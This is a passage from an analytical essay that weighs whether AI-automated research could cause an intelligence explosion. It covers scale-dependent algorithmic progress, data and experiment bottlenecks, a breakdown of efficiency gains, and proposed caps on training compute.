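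Ho argues that estimates of this kind are too high because they credit research effort with progress that came from larger training runs. Suppose research effort grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grew 3-fold. Then r appears to be ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2, which is enough for an explosion. But in the scale-dependent world, only a factor of 1.5 came from new ideas, so r at fixed compute is ln 1.5/ln 2.5, or 0.44.

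He also thinks the estimates could be too low, because they assume software progress has been about 3-fold a year, while his own best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold. With the same growth in research effort, 10-fold progress gives an r of 2.5. If scaling accounts for half of that progress on a logarithmic scale, r falls to about 1.3, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think but still possible. AIs doing research might cause one by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that make much better use of existing budgets. He suspects that both kinds are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them. He still gives perhaps a 15% chance to efficiency improving by five orders of magnitude in one year.

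Tillman thinks scale dependence could change the odds in either direction. Slower past progress at fixed compute is a reason to expect slower progress in an explosion. But if different algorithms become useful at different levels of compute, past progress is a weaker guide to what researchers will find at new levels. If an explosion starts when training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many algorithms that are useless or invisible at 10^27. Tillman suspects larger systems offer more room for improvement, by analogy with organisations, where good management makes more difference with 10,000 people than with ten.

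This second argument is a good reason to be more uncertain about r, but a weaker reason to raise the estimate. The stock of undiscovered ideas may be different at 10^32 FLOP, but only loose analogies suggest that it is larger. The argument also makes an explosion more likely only after a large increase in compute, so it doesn't address Ho's point about an explosion with today's chips.

### Replies about data and experiments

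Better data might get around the limit on training compute. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay, although training compute hadn't grown much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If so, AI systems might keep improving by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning. But data improvements can also depend on scale. Tillman expects reinforcement learning on checkable problems to work better in larger models, although he knows of no conclusive measurements.

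Another worry is that an intelligence explosion would run out of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

The essay accepts that two problems would slow an explosion. Developers now improve data largely by extracting what human experts already know, but AI systems that surpass those experts would have to create better data themselves. AI systems also understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and no such literature would exist for methods AI had just invented.

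The essay argues that progress would still accelerate because each problem makes every stage harder by about the same proportion. In the Jones equation, this lowers θ, the productivity of research, so each doubling takes longer but r doesn't change. The argument fails if the problems add proportionally more difficulty as AI moves further beyond human experts, because that would raise β and lower r.

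The essay treats scale-dependent algorithms as a more serious obstacle. If progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also be half as large, which the essay says could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Halving the median of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck, so it doesn't contradict the essay's title, but it means that someone who expects an explosion can take less reassurance from the answer about data.

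Experiments are another use of compute that AI researchers can't easily do without. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large. Suppose a company has enough compute for experiments each year to match 50 of its largest training runs. It can test 50 ideas at full size or 50,000 at a thousandth of full size. Millions of AI researchers could propose more ideas, but they couldn't increase either number without making the runs more efficient. Scale dependence tightens this limit if the best ideas show their value only near full size.

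The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste can cause an explosion without extra compute or better coding if research taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this has a 38% chance of happening. Lifland also notes that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out.

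But taste comes partly from experience with experiments, and some of it goes out of date when methods change. It is also hard to judge from small runs how an idea will do in large ones. A mixture of experts was worse than a dense model in some of the smallest tests described earlier, so a researcher with excellent judgement about small models might have rejected it.

### What belongs in the efficiency term

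In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes divides progress into five components. They behave so differently that a single growing efficiency number may misrepresent them.

| Component | Byrnes's assessment | How a progress model could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, then under 10-fold since 2018 | New ideas, with gains that depend on scale |
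| Longer context windows | Important but hard to quantify | A separate capability |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | About 3- to 20-fold, depending on the starting point | Part of the compute term, with a ceiling |
| Better data, including training on other models' outputs | Important, size unknown for training | A separate input that interacts with algorithms |
| Post-training, tools and images | Not really a gain in efficiency | Separate capabilities |

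Byrnes estimates core algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the correction to the split between parameters and data. Fitting software to hardware can't provide endless exponential growth, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

It can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of capacity, buys more, and finds that communication between them reduces utilization to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and a forecaster multiplies that gain by the full growth in compute, the forecast includes the same improvement twice. By one commenter's figures, large training runs used about 30% of capacity in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025, which suggests that much of this engineering work only keeps up with growing clusters.

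Byrnes splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the software to the hardware and 8 for data. He chose these guesses to show that the account is possible, and he assumes that the four factors multiply.

The estimate for the core algorithm is open to dispute. A commenter listed about 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon and finer-grained experts. A coauthor replied that the team knew of such techniques but had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. Byrnes's allowance of another factor of 2 for omitted techniques is a guess.

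Even people who accept Byrnes's account draw opposite conclusions from it. One commenter concluded that software improvements would run out quickly without more compute, so progress would be fairly slow after AI automates research. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff, because he thinks a different kind of AI will replace language models and need much less compute and training data. On that view, low returns to improving language models show that researchers reach the limits of a method quickly, as they would with the new kind of AI.

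### Limits on training compute

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would cap the size of training runs. Tillman cites a draft international agreement that would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also restrict algorithmic research, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year.

Scale dependence would keep the cap effective for longer. Over five years, the effective compute of a run at the cap rises 243-fold in the scale-free world but only 7.6-fold in the scale-dependent world. Regulators in the scale-dependent world would therefore have less need to restrict research or keep lowering the cap. Gundlach and colleagues similarly expect regulation and shortages of energy or chips to slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

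There are several reasons not to rely on the lower figure:

- A cap on individual runs doesn't limit total compute. Companies could use the remaining chips for more experiments at the permitted size, which would speed up the search for ideas that work there.
- Some gains shrink with scale. Filtering training text helps most when compute is scarce, so a cap would preserve its value.
- Better data and post-training have raised capability without always needing larger training runs. The evidence that half of progress depends on scale comes from pretraining loss and says little about them.

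Regulators could instead let compute grow and try to slow the discovery of new algorithms. Tillman cites AI 2040, a plan that would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. He argues that the slowdown would be hard to enforce, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. An idea with a 1.2-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP might look like noise or good tuning. If its gain grows with compute as C^0.1, about as fast as the gain from a mixture of experts, it reaches 4.8-fold at 10^32 FLOP, and even a poor implementation would clearly beat the old method.
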